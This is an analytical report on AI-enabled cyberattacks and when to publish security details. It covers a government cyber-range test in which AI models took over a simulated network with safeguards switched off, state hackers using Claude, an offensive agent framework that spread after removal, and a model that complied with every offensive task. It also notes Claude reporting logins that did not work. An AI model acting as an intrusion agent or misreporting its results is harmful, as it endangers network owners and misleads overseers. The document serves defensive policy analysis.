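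### How the NCSC used the Zero Energy result

In December 2026 the NCSC gave organisations instructions based on a test of AI models. AISI had just reported that two OpenAI models could take over Zero Energy, its simulated company network, which has no deliberately planted way in. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. The NCSC asked them to disconnect systems that don't need internet access and to patch the rest "within hours (rather than days)". It said that organisations that can't scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system should plan to replace or remove it, and assume in the meantime that intruders may already be inside.

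| The NCSC's advice | Detail of the test that supports it | What the test left open |
|---|---|---|
| Redo old risk analyses | Two models succeeded in every completed run, at a median model cost of $168 for the newer one | How often they would succeed against a real company |
| Reduce exposure to the internet | The models found a route that nobody had planted | Whether they could have got in from outside |
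| Patch within hours | The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes | Whether faster patching would have stopped the models |
| Monitor systems and be ready to isolate them | The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours, long enough for a person to step in | Whether the models could have avoided detection |

The test most strongly supports the advice on risk analyses. A company that assessed its risks in 2025 may have accepted some weaknesses because only a skilled team could have exploited them, which is no longer a safe assumption. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which always succeeded in the test, only four months after GPT-5.6 Sol, which never did, so even an analysis from early 2026 may need review.

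Zero Energy gives weaker support to the advice on internet exposure, because a setup error let the models reach internal services from the start. Its result mostly concerns what an intruder can do once inside. The NCSC's own cases from November are better evidence, because AI agents attacked internet-facing services.

Zero Energy is also weak evidence for patching within hours, because its machines were nearly up to date. Models that can break into a well-kept network can presumably break into a neglected one, so the result is a good reason to retire old equipment. But it doesn't show that patching in four hours makes a company much safer than patching in four days. AI systems that turn fixes into working exploits, such as exploit_agent, are better evidence for patching quickly.

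The largest gap in defenders' knowledge is how many ordinary companies the latest models could compromise. The NCSC considers it "possible – perhaps likely" that they could compromise a proportion of British enterprise networks, but that could mean 2% or 40%. It is most concerned about networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a government-backed set of basic controls, or the Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding standard for essential services. It also warned that the result was not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today" and thought defenders could probably detect such attacks. To narrow down the proportion, someone would have to test the models on copies of typical company networks with security teams responding.

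AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result doesn't show what someone with an ordinary account could do. According to Thesis9, OpenAI tightened the safeguards at launch and offers the more permissive version only to approved security users. The NCSC's deadline therefore depends largely on when open-weight models reach comparable capability, because attackers can remove their safeguards. The NCSC expects that to happen during 2027.

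Even this warning will be too short for some defenders. If open-weight models keep to their recent pace, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra as early as March. A hospital that starts a nine-month replacement of its records system in December will not finish until September. It would have to isolate the old system or monitor it closely in the meantime.

### What critics wanted from the GTG-1002 report

Security teams expect a report on a real attack to help them search for the attackers. Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, the Chinese state group that used Claude in its intrusions, disappointed many of them. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, complained that it had no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human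 work*.

Others agreed. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant known as Kostas T, who called Anthropic's report "90% Flex 10% Value". An offensive security specialist known as djnn said such reports usually include domain names, file fingerprints, the attackers' tools and a list of techniques from the MITRE framework. djnn also asked how an incident response team could recognise an AI agent on its network.

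Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but also wanted to see prompts, code samples and the points where the AI failed or people had to intervene. Without these details, she wrote, defenders would find it harder to anticipate what comes next.

Indicators would have let a company search its logs for GTG-1002 the same day. The details Easterly wanted would help it prepare for other attackers who use AI. For example, Anthropic said that Claude sometimes reported logins that didn't work, but it didn't say how often. If defenders knew how often an agent tries such logins, they could better judge how many failed attempts should trigger an alert.

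Beaumont's two complaints partly undercut each other. In another post, quoted in a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database, he wrote that the "operational impact should likely be zero" because existing detections would probably catch the open-source tools. If he was right, most companies lost little by not getting the indicators. The indicators would have mattered most to victims Anthropic didn't know about, such as any the group attacked without using Claude.

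Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. It did not want to make the indicators public. A hospital without such an agreement could therefore benefit only through a supplier that had one.

The research and advisory firm Forrester acknowledges in *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* that AI companies' threat reports are partly marketing. But it argues that critics shouldn't judge these companies by the standards of the best security vendors, because AI companies see things that nobody else can. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They’re Happening* (2026) adds that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on Anthropic's platform.

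A month before Anthropic's report, the security firm Volexity published one with indicators and techniques for UTA0388, a group with suspected links to China. Volexity had to infer from the pace and variety of the group's campaigns, and from its nonsensical decisions, that it was using language models. Anthropic could see the AI's work directly but had less access to what the attackers left on victims' machines.

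This difference excuses Anthropic for omitting some of the indicators, but not for omitting a list of techniques, because it could see which techniques the attackers used. OpenAI had mapped attackers' behaviour to the MITRE framework in a report a month earlier. Anthropic did not publish its count of GTG-1002's techniques until June 2026, when Guru and colleagues' analysis of a year of banned accounts also named several of them.

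### Six sources of knowledge, and how long they may last

Defenders may soon find it harder to learn how attackers use AI. In *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, Wehner (2026) identifies six sources of this information and asks whether they will last.

| Source | Who holds it | What could reduce its value |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI capabilities | Governments, AI companies and testing organisations | Models outgrow the tests, or the testers keep results private |
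| Defenders' use of AI to find flaws and test their own networks | AI companies, security firms and system owners | Commercial interests shape what they publish |
| Open-source AI tools for security testing | Anyone | Developers stop publishing them, or models write their own scaffolds |
| Criminal forums and markets | Researchers and companies that monitor them | Criminals move to private channels |
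| Investigations after attacks | Victims and the firms they hire | Attackers hide their use of AI, and victims keep incidents private |
| AI companies' usage records | The AI companies | Attackers switch to open-weight models or split work between providers |

Wehner is more optimistic about tracking what AI systems can do than about tracking what attackers do with them. Testers can build harder tests, although they are struggling to keep up. In June, AISI still had an unreleased cyber range, Doing Life, that no model had solved. But the Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, and Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, had expected it to stay unsolved for much longer.

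AI companies' usage records are the most detailed source of information about attackers, but they could become much less complete if attackers switch to open-weight models. Wehner expects attackers to leave monitored services if open-weight models become about as cost-effective, if safeguards on closed models become too restrictive, or if most attacks don't need the best models. Cost may already be pushing attackers towards open-weight models. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that they are much cheaper to run.

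Stronger safeguards can therefore reduce what AI companies know about attackers. Suppose 1,000 attackers use AI, 600 of them use closed models, and providers catch half of those 600. If tighter safeguards drive 400 of the 600 to open-weight models, and providers still catch half of the remaining 200, the number of banned accounts will fall from 300 to 100. All 1,000 attackers would still be active, so a fall in banned accounts isn't proof that attacks have declined. The safeguards could still be worthwhile, because they would force attackers to use weaker models.

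Investigations after attacks could replace some of the lost information, because they don't depend on which model the attacker used. But few incidents become public, and Wehner cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. Many investigators also don't look closely enough to tell whether AI was involved. As AI agents get better at hiding evidence of their activity, even careful investigators will find less.

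Evidence from criminal forums can quickly become outdated. One study of forum conversations from January to July 2025 found that criminals were generally sceptical of AI's usefulness for attacks. That may have been accurate then, but models have improved greatly since. The most skilled attackers also rarely discuss their methods on these forums.

Commercial interests can distort the sources that survive. A company that sells AI has more reason to publicise the flaws its model finds and the attacks it stops than the attacks it misses. After Anthropic announced the flaws that Mythos had found, observers argued over its motives and whether smaller models could have found the same flaws. Outsiders could settle such arguments if they had the data, but the company decides what to release. Security firms also decide what to release, and may keep their best information for paying customers.

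Wehner recommends that governments and other funders pay for better ways to tell from the traces of an attack whether AI was used. Researchers could also set up honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract attackers and record what they do. Honeypots can record the activity of agents running on open-weight models, which would not appear in any AI company's records. They would miss attackers who choose their targets carefully and have no reason to visit a decoy.

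If Wehner is right, defenders will still have reasonable evidence for deciding how fast to patch, which depends mainly on what AI can do. They will have less evidence for deciding what to detect, because they will know less about how attackers work.

### Is knowledge the bottleneck?

More information may do little for many defenders, because they can't act on what they already know. The NCSC acknowledged in December that its advice was not new, according to KBY Technologies. NCSC New Zealand similarly advises organisations to find out which of their systems can be reached from the internet, reduce the number of those systems, and assume that intruders will get in. Organisations already had good reasons to do all of this before any AI model solved Zero Energy.

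Daniel Card, another critic of the GTG-1002 report, wrote that most organisations can't stop people from choosing bad passwords or patch the servers they know about, and that attackers still defeat them with simple scripts. Such organisations don't need a detailed account of an AI agent to know what to fix first.

Operators of critical infrastructure also have help that they don't use. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in November that they need to use this help and invest much more. Two weeks later, *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* (Kelly, 2026) reported that MPs considered the UK unprepared for future threats, after a House of Lords committee criticised the government's own preparations. Neither problem comes mainly from a lack of detail about AI.

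But a lack of money can itself result from a mistaken belief. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines "trailing-edge" organisations, which spend very little on security because they assume that attackers have little reason to target them. AI undermines that assumption by making small victims cheaper to attack. Convincing evidence of this could persuade some boards to spend more, and Forrester advises security leaders to use AI companies' reports for that purpose. However, the paper predicts that most of the extra investment will come only after these organisations have suffered substantial damage.

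Information can also make scarce staff more effective. Software makers and researchers disclosed 10,740 vulnerabilities in August 2026. At the average exploitation rate for the first eight months of the year, 0.23%, attackers would exploit about 25 of them. A hospital can't deal with thousands of flaws within hours, but it could quickly fix the few of those 25 that affect its own software. It is hard to learn in time which ones they are. In the GeoServer case, CISA didn't list the flaw as exploited until four days after the intruders had got in.

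Organisations that can't patch a flaw quickly can still use information about how attackers reach it. They need it to choose "compensating controls", which limit the danger without removing the flaw, for instance by blocking outside access to a vulnerable server. GovCIO Media & Research's *Public-Private Threat Sharing Could Give Defenders an Edge* reports that David Imbordino, who directs cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, described work on such controls for people who won't be able to patch fast enough.

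The objection is therefore much stronger for a small hospital than for the companies that supply it. A security firm with hundreds of analysts can write a new detection rule and install it for thousands of customers, but only if it knows what to look for. A software maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. If these suppliers get this information, the hospital can benefit without reading any reports, as long as it can afford their products and keeps them up to date.

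### Does shared threat intelligence reduce harm?

There is little direct evidence that shared threat intelligence reduces harm. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) comes closest. It examines the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community with more than 4,000 members and the largest of its kind known at the time, to find out whether a large community finds more threats and whether free information makes defenders better able to act.

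The volunteers mostly collected information that the security industry already had. Their blocklist of dangerous domains had few false alarms, but it drifted towards ordinary phishing and other general abuse. Only 1.4–3.6% of its domains concerned COVID-19, the community's original subject.

The volunteers added the most when they kept to COVID-19. According to *Helping hands*, existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of all the domains on the list when the community added them, but only 25.1% of the COVID-related ones. Out of 10,000 domains, 140 to 360 would be related to COVID-19, and about 105 to 270 of those would be new to the existing systems. A community that concentrated on AI-enabled attacks might also find things that general security services miss, but only if it didn't drift towards ordinary abuse as the volunteers did.

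These figures measure how much new information the community produced, not how many attacks it prevented. A new domain on a blocklist prevents no harm if attackers have already abandoned it, or if nobody who uses the list would have visited it. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare losses at organisations that received the information with losses at similar ones that didn't. Simply comparing members with non-members would mislead, because organisations that join such communities probably already take security more seriously. Giving applicants access in random order would avoid that problem.

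Who receives the information also affects how certain it has to be. Imbordino wants governments to share information with industry even when they are less confident in it, because attacks now move fast. That makes sense for a security firm that can check the information before using it. But a hospital that automatically blocked 1,000 internet addresses from a list that was 10% wrong would cut itself off from 100 legitimate ones.

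Governments could learn more about what works by telling companies what happened with the information those companies shared. Stephanie Crowe, who heads the Australian Cyber Security Centre, said at the same event that companies often don't hear how the government used their information or whether it was useful. Australia has worked on giving companies this feedback, mainly to build trust. If agencies also recorded which reports helped someone find an intruder or fix a flaw, they would have some evidence of which details are worth collecting.

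## When does publishing details help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing a detail tends to help attackers more than defenders when attackers were unlikely to discover it themselves and few defenders can protect themselves in time. AI weakens the case for secrecy by making attackers more likely to find a flaw on their own, but it also strengthens that case by letting them exploit a published flaw sooner, leaving defenders less time to respond.

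### Information hazards and the dispute over software flaws

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. Some of these risks come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. In cybersecurity, a working exploit is an example. A general idea can also be dangerous, because knowing that something is possible makes people more likely to try it. Even repeating public information can add to the risk if it draws attackers' attention to their best options, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

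Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

Bostrom's paper lists the harms that knowledge can cause but does not weigh them against its benefits. Security researchers have argued about that trade-off for decades. Many software makers wanted researchers to report flaws only to them. Some left the flaws unfixed for months or years, since their customers didn't know about them. In the 1990s, supporters of "full disclosure" responded by publishing all the details immediately, often on the mailing list Bugtraq. They argued that attackers might already know about a flaw, that users could protect themselves only if they knew too, and that embarrassment made companies fix flaws. Critics replied that most attackers did not already know, and that publishing an exploit made it available to all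 of them at once.

Most researchers now follow coordinated disclosure, a compromise whose deadline keeps pressure on the maker to fix the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for vulnerability reports, adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days, has used a 90-day deadline since 2014.

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe argued in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) that AI researchers should not assume that the norms for disclosing software flaws suit their own work. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because the software's maker can write one patch and easily send it to every user. Misuse of AI often has no such remedy. If a model writes convincing phishing messages, a software patch can't stop people from believing them. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask whether attackers would have obtained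 the knowledge anyway, whether they can use it, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard that defence is to spread.

AI hacking tools fall between these cases. Defenders can patch many of the flaws such a tool exploits, but the tool will find others.

### A test for publishing an unfixed flaw

Two of these considerations are enough for a simple test. Suppose a researcher has found a flaw that has no fix, and nobody can protect themselves without hearing about it. Let r be the chance that attackers find the flaw unaided, and m the share of defenders who would protect themselves in time after publication, for instance by disconnecting the vulnerable program. If D is the damage that attackers could do with every defender exposed, then

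expected harm if the flaw stays secret = r × D

expected harm if the researcher publishes = (1 − m) × D

Publication is better when 1 − m is smaller than r, which means

m > 1 − r

If r is 30%, publication reduces harm only when more than 70% of defenders protect themselves in time. If r is 80%, more than 20% is enough.

Suppose 1,000 organisations run the program and r is 30%. If the researcher keeps the flaw secret, an average of 300 organisations are open to attackers who know about it. If the researcher publishes, 400 remain open when 60% of the organisations react in time, and 200 remain open when 80% react in time.

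AI raises r by letting attackers search more code, and lowers m by letting them turn a description into an exploit before many defenders have read it. The figures below are illustrative.

| Situation | r | m needed | m achieved | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30% | 70% | 75% | Publish |
| AI only helps attackers find flaws | 60% | 40% | 75% | Publish |
| AI only helps attackers exploit published flaws | 30% | 70% | 35% | Keep secret |
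| AI does both | 60% | 40% | 35% | Keep secret, narrowly |

In this example, the better choice between publication and secrecy leaves 25% of the possible damage without AI and 60% with both effects of AI. AI does not clearly favour either choice.

The same reasoning applies to deadlines in coordinated disclosure. If attackers would find a flaw once a year on average, and discoveries come at random, the chance that they find it within a 90-day deadline is about 22%. If AI makes them ten times faster, the chance rises to about 92%. The researcher would have to shorten the deadline to nine days to bring it back to 22%. Few makers can write, test and release a fix that quickly, so shorter deadlines help only if makers also get faster.

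### What the test leaves out

The test assumes that a flaw does the same damage however many attackers know about it. But a group that finds a flaw itself may save it for a few valuable targets, while publication gives it to everyone. If publication triples the damage to each unprotected organisation, m has to exceed 1 − r/3. With r at 80%, the threshold for m rises from 20% to about 73%.

The test also assumes that secrecy protects nobody. That is wrong if the maker is preparing a fix or can warn its main customers privately, which is the main argument for coordinated disclosure. Suppose r is 50%, and private warnings would protect 60% of defenders before attackers find the flaw. Secrecy then leaves 20% of the possible damage (50% × 40%), so publication is better only if m exceeds 80%.

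The test omits some benefits of publication. When a flaw is public, other programmers can learn to avoid the same mistake, outsiders can check whether the danger is real, and the maker finds it harder to delay a fix. Because the test covers one flaw at a time, it also leaves out how publication discourages makers from ignoring the next report.

The formula also averages across organisations, so publication may do more harm than it indicates if 80% protect themselves but the other 20% are mostly hospitals. Nobody knows r or m in advance, and a researcher who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to estimate both generously, while a maker who wants to avoid embarrassment has a reason to do the opposite.

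### Why a fix gives the flaw away

Publishing a fix for a software flaw shows attackers where the flaw was, even if the maker publishes no description, because the changed lines of code point to it. Systems such as exploit_agent can use that clue.

Once a fix is out, r is therefore close to 100% for any flaw worth exploiting, so even a small m justifies publishing a description. Defenders with hundreds of fixes to install need to know which are urgent, which systems are affected and what an attack would look like in their logs. A maker who withholds this information mostly keeps it from defenders.

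Publishing a working exploit is different, because it saves attackers the remaining work. Project Zero normally waits 30 days after a fix before it publishes technical details, to give users time to install the update. The delay protects users only from attackers who can't work out the flaw from the fix, and GLM-5.3's cheap Firefox exploits suggest there will soon be fewer such attackers.

Open-source projects also often publish a fix before they release the update that contains it, so attackers can learn about the flaw before users can install the update. Projects can reduce this risk by preparing security fixes in private and publishing the code and the update together. But that makes it harder for volunteers to review the fix, which may increase the risk of a faulty update.

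### HAWK, a scheme that nobody used yet

Three cases from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, tested publication policy in the second half of 2026. The first concerned HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove that a message or program comes from the holder of a secret key. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most of today's signature schemes if engineers build large enough machines.

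Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview and one researcher found a much faster attack on HAWK. For the smallest key size, the attack cut the expected work from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to US government and industry partners, and published the attack with demonstration code on 28 July. Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the designers withdrew HAWK the day after publication.

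HAWK is an easy case because no system used it. Publication exposed nobody, and it stopped the scheme from becoming a standard that would have been expensive to replace. Although r hardly matters when there is no one to attack, attackers might well have found the weakness too. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) that the attack needed no new mathematics and extended well-known tools.

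The more hazardous part of the publication may have been the account of how Anthropic got the result. The search took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, and the person guiding the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. For a second result, on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES, Anthropic also published the prompts and a record of the model's reasoning. Neither result endangers a system in use, but any well-funded attacker can learn from the two together that the approach may work on other schemes.

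Publishing the method also let outside cryptographers help check the results, which they couldn't do without the details. Anyone can run the HAWK code and see that it works, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result.

### RSA keys that should have been gone

RSA is an older method of encryption and signing. Its security depends on the difficulty of factoring a very large number, or finding the two primes that multiply to make it. In November, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack 1,024-bit RSA keys. According to *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026), keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

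The agents cut the computing needed to forge one signature from 1,380 years on a single processor core to 391 (Antipov, *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, 2026). The attacker also needs a service that will sign data the attacker chooses, and has to send it about four billion requests. Academic researchers had already published a practical forgery against 1,024-bit keys in September, according to TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026). Attackers therefore already had the method, and DeepMind mainly contributed faster code and better-organised calculations.

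Most defenders had stopped using 1,024-bit RSA keys long before. McPherrin (2026) notes in *I’ve factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…* that the certificate system behind secure websites dropped them more than ten years ago. The US standards agency NIST has also long barred new signatures with such keys, though it still allows people to check old signatures.

The organisations that still use these keys have ignored a decade of advice, so another paper will probably persuade few of them. If m is only 10% for this group, publication passes the test only when r exceeds 90%. The forgery method met that condition because it was already public.

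DeepMind's other result, a way to factor many keys together, is harder to judge. After preparation that costs about as much as breaking one key, breaking each additional key would cost about a thirtieth as much. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates the cost of breaking one 1,024-bit key at about $30 million. If both figures are right, the cost of breaking 100 keys would fall from $3 billion to about $130 million.

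Few attackers other than states could spend that much, and states employ cryptographers who might find the method themselves. But nobody can show that r was above 90%. The better argument for publishing is that nobody has yet implemented the method, and the 30-fold saving is only theoretical. Owners of old keys have some time to replace them, and a concrete price for the attack may persuade a few who ignored general advice.

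### The discoveries that nobody has described

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

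Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed that they had found the weaknesses independently while testing unreleased models. *Anthropic, OpenAI confirm weaknesses in internet crypto* (Ferris, 2026) reports that they had told the US government and were withholding the details. According to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), they did not disclose which algorithms are affected, what an attack would cost or whether it requires a quantum computer.

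Full publication would almost certainly fail the test, because replacing cryptography takes years. US agencies have until 2030 or 2031 to convert their most important systems and until 2035 to convert the rest. If 5% of systems could switch in time after publication, r would have to exceed 95% for publication to pass.

Defenders also don't need the details to protect themselves. A bank can adopt post-quantum methods without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, and both companies say the weaknesses don't affect the new US standards. In an invented example where r is 50% and the warning leads 40% of systems to switch before attackers find the flaw, 30% of the possible damage would remain, against 95% after full publication. The example shows why a general warning can be much safer than either silence or full disclosure when a replacement already exists.

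Secrecy may not last, however. Two leading AI companies found the weaknesses separately within months of each other, so another developer could too. This is weaker evidence about criminals, who lack the same models and computing budgets. Knowing that there is something to find also makes the search easier. According to Coinlive, EigenCloud founder Sreeram Kannan claimed that two students on his team used AI agents to replicate about 80% of an undisclosed Google result on quantum attacks in a weekend. Kannan was promoting his own team's work, so the figure deserves caution. If it is roughly right, keeping the details of an announced result secret may not delay others for long.

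Attackers can also get hints from defensive measures. The NSA listed encryption methods to remove from sensitive systems, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, but did not say that anyone had broken them. In March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of key used by certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites. Attackers can use these steps to narrow their search, but the steps don't identify the flaw, because they also make sense as preparation for quantum computers.

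The vague warning also hurt defenders. A bank with 5,000 systems can't tell which to convert first if it doesn't know which algorithms are weak. Rumours had spread before the agencies spoke. On 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining a claim that someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). After the announcement, experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still adopt new algorithms quickly (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Eight large technology companies backed the government's advice (ABC News, 2026, *'Do not ignore this'*).

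Part of the confusion came from a different set of results, which Anthropic published on 30 November. These concern lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, found that the new attack would need vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible. The result was safe to publish because attackers can't use it, and it is useful to designers of future standards. Anthropic published this discovery while withholding another in the same week, which is consistent with the test.

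CIRG also wants AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Such negative results are fairly safe to share. They might save attackers time, but they would help defenders decide which replacements to trust.

### From a summary score to a working scaffold

Reports on what AI systems can do involve similar choices about which details to publish, even if they describe no particular flaw. A detail is more dangerous to publish if it saves an attacker more work.

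| Detail published | What defenders gain | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Summary score, such as 12 successes in 12 runs | A reason to review old risk analyses | A hint about which model to use |
| Time and cost per attempt | A basis for response times and budgets | Evidence that an attack could pay |
| Techniques, in the categories of the MITRE framework | A list of what to detect | Little, if the techniques are familiar |
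| Where the AI failed or set off alarms | Evidence of which defences work | A list of problems to solve |
| Full record of a run, with prompts | Material for building and testing detectors | A method to copy, perhaps including a way around safeguards |
| Working scaffold or exploit | A tool for testing their own networks | The same tool, ready to use |

Publishing more detail increases the danger more steadily than it helps defenders. An attacker can use a scaffold the day it is published, but a hospital with nobody to run it gets no benefit.

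Attackers can also easily discover some information that sounds dangerous. When SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the offensive tasks. Attackers could learn from this finding which model would comply, but anyone could have learned the same thing by downloading the model and asking. So r was close to 100%, and withholding the finding would mainly have misled defenders.

Information about where an AI system fails is the hardest to classify. It is among the most useful information for defenders, and Jen Easterly wanted Anthropic to include it in its account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. If a report says that an agent always triggers decoy machines, defenders can install more decoys, but attackers can teach the agent to recognise them. Publication helps defenders more if the failure is hard to correct, such as an agent's need to try many passwords, and helps attackers more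 if one extra line in a prompt would fix it.

A full record or a scaffold may be worth sharing with security firms that can build defences from it, even if publishing it would be a mistake.

### ARTEX after its removal from GitHub

Developers sometimes try to withdraw a tool after publishing it. ARTEX, the agentic offensive framework that attackers used widely in the autumn of 2026, was free on the code-sharing site GitHub until 8 October, when its developer removed it and announced that it would become closed source. Security companies had already linked it to intrusions by state-aligned groups.

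The removal did not stop the spread of ARTEX. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels, or consoles, that anyone could reach on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the removal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to 900 to 1,300 a week after the removal.

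An English translation appeared on GitHub the day the original disappeared. By 24 November, GitHub users had copied the translation more than 6,900 times. Other people released modified versions under new names, so removing the original did not stop development.

The researchers counted internet addresses rather than attackers using ARTEX. A console that moved to a new server counts twice, and many consoles belong to security researchers and companies testing their own defences. Half of the consoles stayed reachable for eight days or less. These problems affect the figures both before and after the removal, so they probably can't explain such a large increase, although security researchers' interest may have grown as ARTEX became better known.

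The figures also don't show that the removal caused the increase, because ARTEX was already spreading. If consoles appeared as slowly in June and July as in August, about 700 of the 831 earlier consoles must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October. That is roughly 130 a week, more than ten times the August rate. News of the removal may have encouraged people to save a copy, which would fit Bostrom's warning about suppression, but so may the reports that linked ARTEX to successful attacks.

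Official warnings may have drawn more attention to ARTEX. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert about the tool, people were copying the English version about once every two minutes. Some of them were surely defenders who wanted to study it. The warnings were still worth publishing, because attackers were already using the tool and defenders needed to know what to look for. But naming a tool that anyone can download can also lead more attackers to it. An agency can reduce this risk by describing the behaviour that such tools share.

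Withdrawing a tool can work if few people have a copy, or if the tool depends on a service that its developer can switch off. ARTEX met neither condition, because it ran on its users' own servers. By October, the developer could still control who got the next official version, but not who had the existing ones.

The original release may have done real harm, even though attackers could already download PentAGI and similar frameworks. The Hacker News reports that ARTEX had by far the most exposed consoles of these frameworks, although it was the newest. The counts for PentAGI and Cairn are somewhat too low, because both were online before the researchers' data began, but the gap still suggests that a convenient new tool can reach many people who had not used the alternatives. A developer estimating r for a scaffold should therefore ask whether attackers would otherwise have had something as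 easy to use, not only whether they could have found something similar.

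## How can details reach defenders without reaching attackers?

Details can reach defenders fairly safely if they go first to the few organisations, such as software makers and security firms, that can use them to protect many others. A hospital, for example, then receives a fix or a detection rule instead of the details behind it. Each way of doing this leaves some defenders out, and none keeps the details secret indefinitely.

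### What leaks and who is left out

| Method | What can still leak | Who is left out |
|---|---|---|
| Delay until a fix exists | The location of the flaw, once the fix is out | Everyone during the delay, and later anyone who can't install the fix |
| Redaction | Hints about what is missing | Analysts who need the missing part |
| Sharing labels | Anything a recipient passes on against the rules | Organisations outside the permitted group |
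| Sector sharing centres | Anything a member leaks or an intruder steals from a member | Non-members, and members with nobody to read the reports |
| Proof without content | The existence and date of a finding | Everyone who needs to act on it |
| Trusted access to models | The model's abilities, through stolen or dishonest accounts | Defenders who can't pass the vetting |

The usual method for software flaws is to delay publishing the details. In May 2026, a few weeks after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice* reported that 90-day disclosure periods were under way. Delay works best when one company makes the software. If 40 products contain the same flawed component, someone has to tell 40 makers, and any of them could expose the other 39 makers' customers by releasing its fix early.

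Intelligence agencies often write a second, less secret version of a report, called a "tear line", for people without full clearance. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, considers this essential for sharing information about AI threats with companies. It works well when the secret is how an agency learned something, because a company can block an internet address without knowing who supplied it. But it works badly if defenders need the dangerous details themselves. To detect an AI agent, for example, a security firm needs a record of what the agent did, and a version without the commands may not have enough detail to be useful.

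Security teams label shared information with the Traffic Light Protocol. Red restricts it to the people in the exchange, amber to their organisations and clients who need it, and green to the wider security community. Clear sets no limit. Nothing technical enforces these labels, so they depend on recipients wanting to keep receiving information. They can also block useful sharing, because a stricter version of amber excludes clients, and a security firm that receives a warning under it can't alert the hospitals it protects.

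In the United States, many industries have an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which collects reports from its members and shares them with the others. A hospital can learn about attacks on other hospitals this way without learning which ones were hit. But joining takes staff time and often money, which small clinics may not have.

Someone who finds a flaw can publish a hash, or fingerprint, of its description to prove later that they had written it by that date, without revealing the details now. When Anthropic launched Glasswing in April, it published hashes of its notes on many unfixed flaws and promised to release the details once fixes were in place. Anyone can then hash the released details and check that the hashes match. A match proves that Anthropic had the text in April, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

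A hash can also reveal the hidden text if that text is easy to guess. If the text contains only the name of one of 10,000 programs and one of 100 types of flaw, an attacker could hash all million combinations in seconds and find the match. Writing a long report, or adding a string of random characters to a short one, prevents this.

### The exchange among AI developers

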